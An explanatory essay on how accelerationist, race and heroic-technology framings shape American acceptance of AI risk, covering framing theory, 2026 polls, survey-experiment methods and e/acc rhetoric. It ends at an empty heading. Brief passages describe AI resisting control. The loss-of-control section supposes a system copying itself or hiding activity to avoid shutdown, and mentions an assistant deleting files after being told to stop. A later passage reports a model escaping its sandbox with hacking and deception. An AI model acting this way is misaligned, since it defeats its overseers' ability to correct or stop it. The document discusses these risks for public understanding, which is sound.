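# How rhetorical framings of AI development shape public acceptance of its risks

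## Framing, risk acceptance and the state of public opinion

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. A company may present a new artificial intelligence (AI) system as a step towards curing disease, a politician as a move in a contest with China, and a worried researcher as a step towards machines that nobody can control. Each description may be accurate. When the choice of description changes the opinions people state about AI, researchers call the change a framing effect.

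Framing matters for AI because many of the people who build it also warn that it could go catastrophically wrong. Those who want to press ahead anyway address a public that has heard about the danger, and they tend to use three kinds of language. Accelerationist language presents faster AI development as a duty and delay as the greater harm. Race language presents AI development as a contest that one country or company must win. Heroic-technology language presents AI as a great human achievement or rescue, and its builders as heroes. Speakers often mix the three. Vox, in *AI that's smarter than humans?* (2023), traced the hope of salvation through technology back to medieval religious thinkers, and described how in the United States it combined with the profit motive and talk of a race against foreign military powers.

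Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. This rarely arises with ordinary software because the operator can close the program. Researchers worry about more capable systems that work towards a goal for long stretches without supervision. Such a system might act to prevent a shutdown because being shut down would keep it from reaching its goal. For instance, it might copy itself to other computers or conceal its activity. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would ban "superintelligent" AI, which Common Dreams reported means programs that could surpass human cognition and resist human attempts to shut them down.

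Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or human extinction. Losing control of an AI system could lead to a catastrophe, but so could people using a system they fully control to make a biological weapon. A loss of control may also cause only limited harm, as when an automated assistant keeps deleting files after its user tells it to stop.

### Emphasis frames and equivalence frames

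Scholars have used "frame" in several conflicting ways. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) distinguished frames in communication, the words and images a speaker chooses, from frames in thought, a person's sense of what matters in a situation. A framing effect occurs when a speaker's words change what the listener treats as important. Druckman also separated the effects of restating the same information from the effects of stressing different information.

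An equivalence frame states the same facts in different words. The standard demonstration, which Druckman recounts, is an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked one group to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. Programme A would save 200 people for certain. Programme B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group 72% chose A. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under A, 400 people would die. Under B, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group 78% chose B, compared with 28% in the first.

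Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%. A newspaper could report this as a 10% chance of catastrophe or a 90% chance of avoiding one. Readers who would favour further AI development after seeing the 90% headline but oppose it after seeing the 10% headline are responding to the wording alone.

An emphasis frame stresses one relevant consideration, such as rivalry or safety, over others. One of Druckman's examples is a study in which people tended to support government spending on the poor when the question mentioned giving poor people a chance to get ahead, and to oppose it when the question mentioned higher taxes. The argument over slowing AI down has the same structure. According to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so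 that regulation could catch up, while President Donald Trump resisted one because China might gain an advantage. A slowdown could make AI safer and also help China, so a listener can believe both claims and still have to decide which matters more.

The distinction between equivalence and emphasis effects matters for how worrying a framing effect is. Druckman's minimal test of competent judgement is preference invariance, which requires that people's preferences not depend on arbitrary features of how a choice is described. Equivalence effects fail this test, but emphasis effects do not necessarily fail it, because a message that mentions China, for example, may raise a consideration relevant to the decision. Druckman concluded that citizens mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way, with isolated exceptions. Accelerationist, race and heroic-technology language all work mainly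 by emphasis, so a shift in opinion after such a message is not in itself proof of manipulation. How worrying the shift is depends largely on whether the message's claims are true and whether the consideration it stresses deserves the attention.

### What accepting a risk involves

Risk acceptance is willingness to go ahead with AI development despite a recognised danger, which is different from believing the danger is small. Someone who sees a one in ten chance of extinction and still wants to build the technology accepts the risk, while someone who puts the chance at zero sees no risk to accept.

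A message can change five things that bear on acceptance:

- perceived likelihood, or how probable the harm seems
- perceived severity, or how bad the harm would be if it came
- willingness to trade danger for benefit
- support for rules on AI development
- the priority a person gives to AI among other public issues

How dangerous people think AI is, how willing they are to accept that danger and how much it affects their vote can change separately. A speech about China may make listeners more willing to accept the danger without changing how large they think it is. A film about a rogue machine may make AI seem more dangerous to viewers who still give the cost of living more weight when they vote. A single survey question about whether AI is good or bad would miss both changes. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) points out that attitudes have cognitive,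 emotional and behavioural parts, and that what people think does not translate directly into how they act. The paper uses a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies, the great majority of which concern what people think, so there is less evidence on what people feel and do about AI.

Political psychologists often write an attitude as a weighted sum:

A = Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here A is the overall attitude, vᵢ is how good or bad consideration i seems, and wᵢ is the weight the person gives it. In the example below, the weights add up to 1, so giving one consideration more weight leaves less for the others.

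Take an invented person deciding whether AI companies should press ahead. This person rates the medical benefits of AI at +3, loss of control at −4 and staying ahead of China at +2. After a news item about a new cancer drug, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

A = (0.5 × 3) + (0.3 × −4) + (0.2 × 2) = 1.5 − 1.2 + 0.4 = +0.7

After a news item about an AI system that evaded its operators, the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2:

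A = (0.3 × 3) + (0.5 × −4) + (0.2 × 2) = 0.9 − 2.0 + 0.4 = −0.7

The person has gone from mild support to mild opposition without changing any belief about medicine, control or China. *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects* (Nelson, Oxley and Clawson, 1997) distinguishes framing on this basis from traditional theories of persuasion, which focus on changes in belief. Persuasion would change a value in the invented case. If an engineer convinced the same person that loss of control deserved −1.2 instead of −4, the attitude would return to +0.7 even with the second set of weights. A pollster who recorded only the final attitude could not tell whether the person now saw less danger or had merely stopped focusing on it.

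The value v combines likelihood and severity, so a score of −4 might come from a 40% chance of a harm rated −10 or a 4% chance of a harm rated −100. The weights determine how far a benefit offsets a danger. Support for rules needs a separate sum, since a person at +0.7 may still want compulsory safety tests if they would reduce the danger with little loss to medicine. The sum doesn't include priority, and a strongly negative attitude has little political force if the person who holds it votes on other issues.

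The model simplifies a lot. In practice, messages rarely change only the weights. For example, a speaker who says that China is two months behind draws attention to the rivalry and also makes a claim about it. Some people may also refuse to weigh extinction against any benefit, and a weighted sum can represent that refusal only by giving extinction an enormous negative value.

### American opinion in autumn 2026

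Most of the growth in American unease about AI came before the autumn. In June 2026, 52% of U.S. adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Another 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Such figures depend on which answers a survey offers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with randomly recruited samples and observed that many people choose a middle answer when they can. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

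AI risk made headlines in September. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported that several current and former employees of Anthropic, a leading AI company, had warned that AI could kill everyone, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly argued for a slowdown. People polled that month might just have heard a strong warning.

In an Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said too slow. The headlines probably explain little of this, because 63% had already said in February that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% too slowly, in a Pew survey that included "not sure" among the answers (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). About three-quarters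 of Democrats were concerned about the speed, compared with about half of Republicans.

About 8 in 10 of the AP-NORC respondents, including most in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Because respondents could rate every goal as important, the answers show which goals more people consider important, but not what people would give up for them.

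Quinnipiac University's September poll asked, in the wording Roser quotes, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Roser reads the combined 73% as the share who believe there is a risk. That reading is fair if "a risk" can mean a remote one, since people can worry about an outcome that seems improbable, and the words "could potentially" encourage them to do so.

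Questions about likelihood draw smaller numbers. An October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post asked respondents to rate the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, as The Pulse of NH reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A May and June poll of 3,008 registered voters, discussed in Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, asked whether extinction was likely. A mid-September poll for Politico by the research firm Public First offered a scale of risk levels.

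| Answer | Share | Poll | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac, September | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% | Public First, September | The Blaze |
| High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% | Ipsos, October | The Pulse of NH |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | The Argument, May–June | Jain |
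| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | Public First, September | The Blaze |

Differences in what respondents were asked explain more of the spread from 17% to 73% than differences in samples and dates. These results suggest that most Americans worry about the possibility of extinction, and that roughly a quarter to a third think it is likely or consider the risk high.

Severity is harder to isolate, since most people already know that extinction would be bad. The closest measure is an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But respondents who didn't choose "very serious" may have thought the harm was either mild or unlikely.

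Fear of catastrophe also differs from fear of losing control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using AI against others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

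*Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 81% said safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% said innovation mattered more. In addition, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and 9% opposed them.

People disagreed about how far to restrict AI development. In the CBS News poll, very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the country needed it to compete. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% chose a halt until the safety of powerful systems could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. When Public First asked about a pause to reduce the risks, 48% supported it and 31% wanted development to continue. A permanent stop and a conditional pause are different policies, so these questions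 are not equivalence frames. Advocates on either side can still pick the figure that suits them and describe it as the public's view of stopping AI.

Priority was the weakest of the five measures. In the poll that Jain discussed, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, a quarter of all voters, left AI off their list. Jain's explanation was that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, after which opinion can move fast. The poll preceded the September warnings by three months, so the 6% may have risen since.

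## How framing effects are measured

Researchers try to estimate the treatment effect, the average difference in answers between people who received a message and people who did not. The same person cannot both hear a speech about China and not hear it, so researchers have to compare its listeners with other people, or with the same listeners at an earlier date.

### Random assignment to messages

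In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different texts or questions and compare their answers. Suppose they show a random half of 2,000 respondents an article about the AI race with China. The two halves will contain roughly equal numbers of Republicans, pensioners and software engineers, and will also be similar in traits that nobody recorded. If those who read the article then answer differently from the other half, the cause is either the article or chance. Pollsters can't draw this conclusion by simply asking people what they read and what they think of AI, because people who already fear AI may look for frightening articles.

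*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports an experiment in which three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks, and the third about its positive capabilities. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone or political slant.

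The choice of control group affects what the result means. Researchers can measure opinion without a message by having the control group read nothing, but the gap between that group and the readers then includes the effect of simply thinking about AI. Giving the control group a neutral article about AI removes that effect from the comparison. If researchers only compare two rival frames, the gap could come from either one. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three experiments with 7,867 American adults in which the control group went straight to the questions, while everyone else had to keep a short message on the screen for at least 30 seconds.

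Equivalence frames allow the cleanest comparison. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, one group learned what percentage of an AI system's recommendations were wrong, another learned what percentage were correct, and a control group learned neither. A difference between the first two groups must come from the wording or from chance. Experiments on accelerationist language or language about an AI race rarely allow such a clean comparison, because such language works mainly by stressing some considerations over others.

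### Chance and sample size

Suppose that 1,000 people read a message about China and 1,000 read nothing, and that 60% of the readers and 54% of the others support faster AI development. The effect is 6 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance if the researcher repeated the experiment, is:

SE = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Here that distance is about 4.3 points, so the interval runs from 1.7 to 10.3 points. The message probably raised support, but the experiment is too imprecise to show whether the effect was barely noticeable or large.

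Smaller effects need much larger groups. Power is the chance that an experiment will produce a statistically significant result when an effect of a given size is real. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support, and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 is for 80% power. For a 3-point effect with support near 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0009, or about 4,400 people per group. Detecting a 6-point effect takes about 1,100 per group, because doubling the effect cuts the required sample to a quarter.

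With 1,000 people per group, an experiment would detect a true 3-point effect about 27% of the time. When it did, it would overestimate the effect, because only an observed difference of about 4.4 points or more would be statistically significant. A small experiment that finds no effect may have missed a real one. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading articles about AI safety, but the data were too weak to establish that the reading had an effect.

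Differences between audiences are even harder to detect. If each group of 1,000 contains 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, the 95% interval on the difference between the two parties' treatment effects is nearly ±9 points. Finding a significant effect among Republicans and no significant effect among Democrats doesn't show that the parties respond differently, unless the difference between the two effects is also significant.

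### Before-and-after measurement

Some researchers ask people the same questions before and after they hear a message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of this kind from a Harvard University book talk. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who works in Harvard's physics department, then led a discussion and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

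On average, these 89 people put the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it. But 54 of them gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher answer the second time and 6 a lower one. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their answer and none lowered it, whereas 2 of the 10 self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Researchers can't see these individual changes if they question people only once.

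Without a comparison group, though, it is hard to say what caused the rise. People may have responded to Soares's arguments, to the mood of the room or to answering twice. They had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they started from a median of about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people took only the first survey. If people Soares did not persuade were more likely to leave early, the figures overstate the change.

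A pilot study by the FrameWorks Institute asked 250 people nine questions about AI, showed each of them one of five definitions, and then repeated the questions. Answers improved, and the institute concluded that reading a definition is enough to improve understanding. But every participant read a definition, so practice with the questions could account for part of the improvement.

Researchers can combine the two designs. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, randomly assigning reading packets and questioning people before and after. The combined design gives a more precise estimate because researchers can subtract much of the variation that existed beforehand. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, the experiment needs only about half as many participants. The drawback is that the first set of questions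 may reveal what the study is about or make people feel bound to repeat their earlier answers.

### Forced-choice wording

A forced choice is a survey question that makes respondents pick one of two positions. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, relied heavily on such questions in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026. When the institute launched in 2023, it said in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* that it would "advocate for a cautious approach".

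The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports support for federal oversight of advanced AI under eight framings. In five, respondents chose between two approaches, and in the other three they said whether they supported or opposed a single proposal. The remaining respondents under each framing were not sure.

| Question | Format | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
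|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Choice | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | Support or oppose | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | Choice | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | Choice | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | Choice | 65% | 22% |
| Formal safety review before release | Support or oppose | 65% | 19% |
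| Government-led or company-led standards | Choice | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Support or oppose | 59% | 23% |

A majority favoured oversight under every wording, but its size varied with the wording from 59% to 78%, and a campaigner could quote either figure. The 19-point range can't all be attributed to framing, because the policies differed as well as the words. According to the full questionnaire in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the "no regulation" option in the first row would have placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which few people would defend. The company-led option still included safety standards, which the companies would write and check themselves.

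The survey also did not randomly assign respondents to different wordings. The report mentions split-sample experiments, in which random subsets of respondents see different versions of a question, but the detailed tables from the AI Policy Institute (2026) show about 1,007 answers to every item, so essentially the same people answered all the versions. Their answers to early questions may have influenced later ones.

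Changing the alternative had an even clearer effect than changing the description. When the institute asked respondents to choose between banning new data centers in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the other option was to allow data centers with AI guardrails, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the guardrails. Support for a proposed temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems fell further, from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when it was mandatory safety standards.

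Support for the ban could fall by 19 points without any of these voters changing their minds. Someone who likes data centers with guardrails best, a ban second and data centers without rules least would pick the ban when the only alternative is no rules, and the guardrails when they are offered. The fall shows that many supporters of the ban wanted it only as a substitute for rules, not that new language changed their opinion of data centers.

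A sponsor can still choose which comparison to publicise. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) describes "majority support" for a data center once it has guardrails. Respondents preferred a regulated data center to an unregulated one by 73% to 6%, but support for the regulated one was only 47% when a ban was an option. Race language can leave out alternatives in the same way. A politician who offers a choice between unrestricted American AI and Chinese dominance omits a regulated American industry, which many listeners might prefer to both.

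### Conjoint experiments

Conjoint experiments vary many features of a policy at once. Respondents choose between two policies whose features a computer selects at random, and repeat the task with new combinations. Researchers can then estimate how much each feature contributes to the choice.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a study from July 2026, used this method with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

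- its objective, which was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation
- its authors, who were either governments or technology firms
- its level, which was either national or international

In one task, a respondent might compare a national safety rule written by a government with an international innovation rule written by technology firms. If the person chose the safety rule, the reason would be unclear, since they might care about safety, trust governments or prefer national rules. Over many tasks, however, safety proposals are written by governments as often as by companies and are national as often as international, so these other features balance out. Each respondent judged nine pairs, which produced 256,302 evaluations of proposals.

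The study's main measure is the marginal mean, the average probability that people choose a proposal with a given feature:

MM(safety) = E[Y | objective = safety]

Y is 1 if the respondent chose the proposal and 0 otherwise. The average effect of switching the objective from innovation to safety is the marginal mean for safety minus the marginal mean for innovation. The effect was 12 percentage points in favour of safety, about four times the effect of either other feature. Since respondents chose exactly half of all proposals, this implies that they chose about 56% of safety proposals and 44% of innovation proposals.

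The 12 points understate how often people chose safety when the alternative was innovation. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same objective, so the objective couldn't affect the choice. Excluding those pairs suggests that people chose the safety proposal over the innovation proposal roughly 60% of the time.

The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was weaker in India, and in China the estimated preference was also for safety but was not statistically significant. Respondents who saw AI as risky favoured safety more strongly. People chose the proposal shown first 55.8% of the time, but because the features were mixed at random, this did not favour either objective.

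A conjoint estimate resembles the weights in the weighted-sum model of attitudes, but it combines how much people care about a feature with how different they think its two versions are. A 12-point effect could come from a mild preference that almost everyone shares, or from a strong preference among some respondents while others are indifferent. The proposals also gave no quantities, so a government can't use the result to work out how many months of delay people would accept for a given reduction in danger.

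Lundgren and Tallberg measured existing preferences but didn't test whether rhetoric changes them. A researcher could test this by showing a random half of respondents a speech about China before the conjoint tasks. If the gap between safety and innovation shrank from 12 points to 5 in that half, the speech would have made safety less important to the choice. This would come close to directly measuring the effect of an emphasis frame.

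### Dial tests and focus groups

In a dial test, people turn a dial or move a slider while they watch a speech, and software plots their average reaction second by second. A speechwriter might see approval rise at a promise to cure cancer and drop at a mention of job losses. This helps locate the phrases an audience likes, which a question at the end of the speech can't do. But a viewer who enjoys a line about winning the race with China may be no more willing to accept the risks of AI. Viewers may also respond to the speaker rather than the words, or carry a good mood from one passage into the next. If the researcher has no comparison group and doesn't ask about AI policy, the test mainly measures approval of the performance.

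Focus groups are better than surveys at uncovering how people reason. The FrameWorks Institute held six two-hour online sessions with six people each to see whether participants took up its definitions, explanations and appeals to values when they talked with one another. It also interviewed 100 people individually, in two rounds. Some interviewees heard metaphors, such as one comparing AI to an amplifier that turns up the volume of society's biases. These conversations can expose misreadings that a researcher would not have thought to list as survey answers.

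Focus groups can't show how common a reaction is. Participants influence one another, and one confident speaker can shift the views of the five other people in a group, so 36 participants in six groups provide much less information than 36 separate interviews. Focus groups are most useful for choosing and revising messages that researchers then test in a randomised experiment.

### Content analysis and opinion over time

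Content analysis avoids the artificial setting of these methods by starting from what the media publish. Researchers sort news stories by frame, by hand or with software, and compare the results with polls from the same period. For example, they might measure the share of AI stories each month that mention China. This approach can capture repeated exposure over months or years, which a single survey session cannot reproduce.

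Comparing media coverage with polls makes it hard to tell what caused what. A serious AI accident would produce both frightening articles and frightened voters, even if no article persuaded anyone. Editors may also print more warnings because their readers are already worried. Three years of monthly polls provide only 36 data points, and two trends that both rise over that time will look related whether or not they are. The polling data are often weak too, as Dreksler and colleagues list a lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in research on AI opinion.

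Asking about several subjects in the same survey helps rule out some explanations for a change in opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that 61% of Americans opposed a data center near their home in June and July, 12 points more than four months earlier. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to harm the country stayed at about 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. A general turn against AI should have moved all three figures. This suggests that the rise in opposition has a cause specific to data centers, although two rounds of polling aren't enough to identify it.

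### Threats to validity

Even a large randomised experiment can mislead if its messages differ in more than their framing. Suppose one article says that AI will soon cure several cancers and another says that it may escape human control. Readers of the first may become more favourable to AI because the new information about a benefit persuaded them. People also infer facts that a message does not state. Someone who reads that a safety rule is international may assume that China has agreed to it. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to limit such differences by using labels of similar length and tone, and by describing both benefits and risks before the choices began. Experimenters can also ask readers afterwards what they believe about the facts, and check whether those beliefs changed along with their opinions.

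Many messages bundle several arguments. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. The 84% who agreed had to accept both claims, so the figure doesn't measure how many think the risk is serious. The guardrails in the data-center question could also include worker retraining as well as protection against extreme risks, and some voters may have wanted only the retraining. A researcher can separate the effects of three arguments by randomly including or omitting each one, which produces eight versions of the text.

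Most experiments show each participant only one side of the debate. Outside a survey, someone who reads that America must beat China in AI may soon read a reply that racing makes accidents more likely, and may not finish either article. An experiment that requires people to read a single message measures the message's effect when people give it their full attention and see no opposing argument. To estimate its effect in a real debate, researchers also need groups that read the opposing message or both messages.

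Participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Kestin and Soares acknowledged this risk, since their audience had just listened to a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone. Anonymous polling reduces the pressure to give the expected answer but doesn't remove it. Researchers can disguise the purpose of the study, or measure a decision that requires the participant to give something up.

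Stated beliefs and decisions can differ for other reasons too. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* describes an experiment with 993 respondents, about half of whom read that AI tools could erode students' skills. Those who read this came to believe that unrestricted use would harm quantitative reasoning, while the control group still expected it to help, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. Demand for AI tools barely changed, but support for collective restrictions rose, so measuring only demand would have made the warning look ineffective.

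Many of these studies also recruit people who have signed up to take surveys online. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison among participants, but the effect may differ among people who never join such panels. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 people recruited this way and reports a margin of error of ±4.2 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about ±3.1 points, and the difference is presumably due to heavy weighting. The reported margin doesn't include errors that arise because panel members differ from other voters in ways the weighting misses. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reduced this risk by using a probability-based panel, which recruits members by random selection.

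Inattentive participants tend to make effects look smaller. Lundgren and Tallberg hid an instruction in a question about news sources, and only about 61% of respondents followed it. The preference for safety was slightly stronger among those who did.

Finally, researchers usually measure effects within minutes. The FrameWorks Institute's participants read a message and went directly to the questions, while the Harvard audience answered at the end of the event. An opinion that moves by 6 points may return to its old level by the following week, or it may harden as people hear the message again. To find out, researchers have to contact the same people later without showing them the message again. Some will not reply, and if the message affects who drops out, the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

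## Accelerationist language and its audience

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a loose online movement whose members want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022 and later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. Forbes eventually identified Jezos as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible and has close ties to AI safety research.

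### From Twitter to Andreessen's manifesto

The word "accelerationism" is older than e/acc. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, the philosopher Nick Land tied the explosive growth of the modern world to an "implosion of decision-space", which suggests that people have less room to make decisions as change speeds up.

Beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* set out the new movement's reasoning in July 2022, starting from physics. On this account, matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and use it up. Living things do this well and intelligent ones do it better, so the universe favours both. Markets count as a kind of intelligence because they direct resources to the organisations that make good use of them. Beff argued that regulators can't model a system this complicated, and that their rules suppress the variety that lets it adapt. He concluded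 that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

Beff claimed no particular allegiance to biological life, and expected intelligence to move into machines to spread to the stars. Beff thought machines displacing humanity could be a stage in evolution, whereas most people who warn about losing control of AI assume it would be a disaster. Yet The New Atlantis reports that Beff and another founder, Bayeslord, repeatedly said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, as long as fear did not guide innovation.

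The movement gained followers as warnings about AI reached the news. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in May leaders of several AI companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Marc Andreessen replied in June with an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. According to Fortune (2023), he told an interviewer that he had to write it because of a "hysterical freakout" over AI.

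Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) followed in October. It is a long series of declarations about technology, markets and growth, and AI is only one of its subjects. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes it as formalising a position that e/acc posters already held. The firm was still promoting the manifesto in January 2026, when it re-released a conversation about it between its founders, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023).

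### Delay as a cause of death

Andreessen argues that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls the resulting deaths "a form of murder". The argument works even if the danger of losing control is real, as long as that danger is smaller than the benefit.

The argument draws attention to victims people tend to overlook. If a new drug kills a patient, the family knows what to blame, but nobody can name the patient who would have lived if the drug had arrived a year earlier. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that Andreessen would have had a powerful argument if he had stopped after describing the lives AI could save.

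But a fair count also has to include the lives that a delay might save. Counting only people alive today, a delay saves more lives than it costs when:

Δp × N > L × T

Delaying AI saves lives on balance if the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, multiplied by the number of people the catastrophe would kill, is greater than the number of lives AI would save each year, multiplied by the length of the delay in years. Suppose AI would save 5 million lives a year and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. A one-year delay would lead to 5 million deaths that AI would have prevented, so it would be worth it if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.0625 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. Even if AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the threshold would be only 0.75 percentage points.

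An accelerationist can reply that the chance of catastrophe is close to zero, or that a year's delay would not reduce it. Either could be right, but both are claims about AI systems, and calling delay murder provides no evidence for them. By the same reasoning, any regulator who insisted on clinical trials for a useful drug would be a murderer. Mother Jones also questions how many lives faster AI would save. Child and maternal mortality already have proven remedies, and lawmakers who won't fund those remedies are unlikely to change their minds because a machine recommends them.

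Andreessen argued in his a16z essay that the chance of AI turning on humanity is negligible. He called the idea "a profound category error", saying that AI is code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also asked what observation would prove the warnings wrong. That is a reasonable question, since a warning that fits every possible result can't guide policy.

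The toaster comparison is weaker. A chess program isn't alive either, but it works towards checkmate and counters moves that get in its way. Researchers can test whether an AI system resists shutdown, and they can now examine real incidents. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) mentions one in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", an isolated test environment, and engaged in hacking and deception.

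### Progress as unstoppable

Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* quotes the original e/acc manifesto's claims that the engine of technology and capitalism "cannot be stopped" and that "going back is not an option". Andreessen made a more practical case in the a16z essay, arguing that anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and papers, so stopping its spread would take a world government that monitored every computer.

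People who believe that AI and any danger it brings are inevitable may stop opposing its development while still thinking it could end in disaster. Pollsters would then record less support for a ban, but the cause would be resignation, and the same people might support a ban again if one looked achievable.

The claim is partly right, because knowledge spreads and a single company that stops may only hand its lead to a less careful rival. But preventing AI from ever existing is much harder than slowing the development of the most advanced systems. Copying a finished model is easy, but training a more capable one takes large data centres with specialised chips, which governments can locate and regulate.

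Andreessen also complains in the manifesto that bad ideas "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission, so he evidently believes that public opposition can hold back a powerful technology for decades. His charge that slowing AI is a form of murder likewise assumes that AI can be slowed. He could say that AI is unstoppable in the long run but easy to delay for a few years, though most advocates of a pause are asking only for a delay of that length.

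Another problem for Beff is how to get from what the universe tends to do to what people ought to do. A reader commenting under the notes imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because nature intends her nutrients to feed younger organisms. Even if the doctor is right about the nutrients, the woman has every reason to want treatment. Similarly, people could have good reason to resist a future without humans even if the physics is correct.

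### Stagnation as the greater danger

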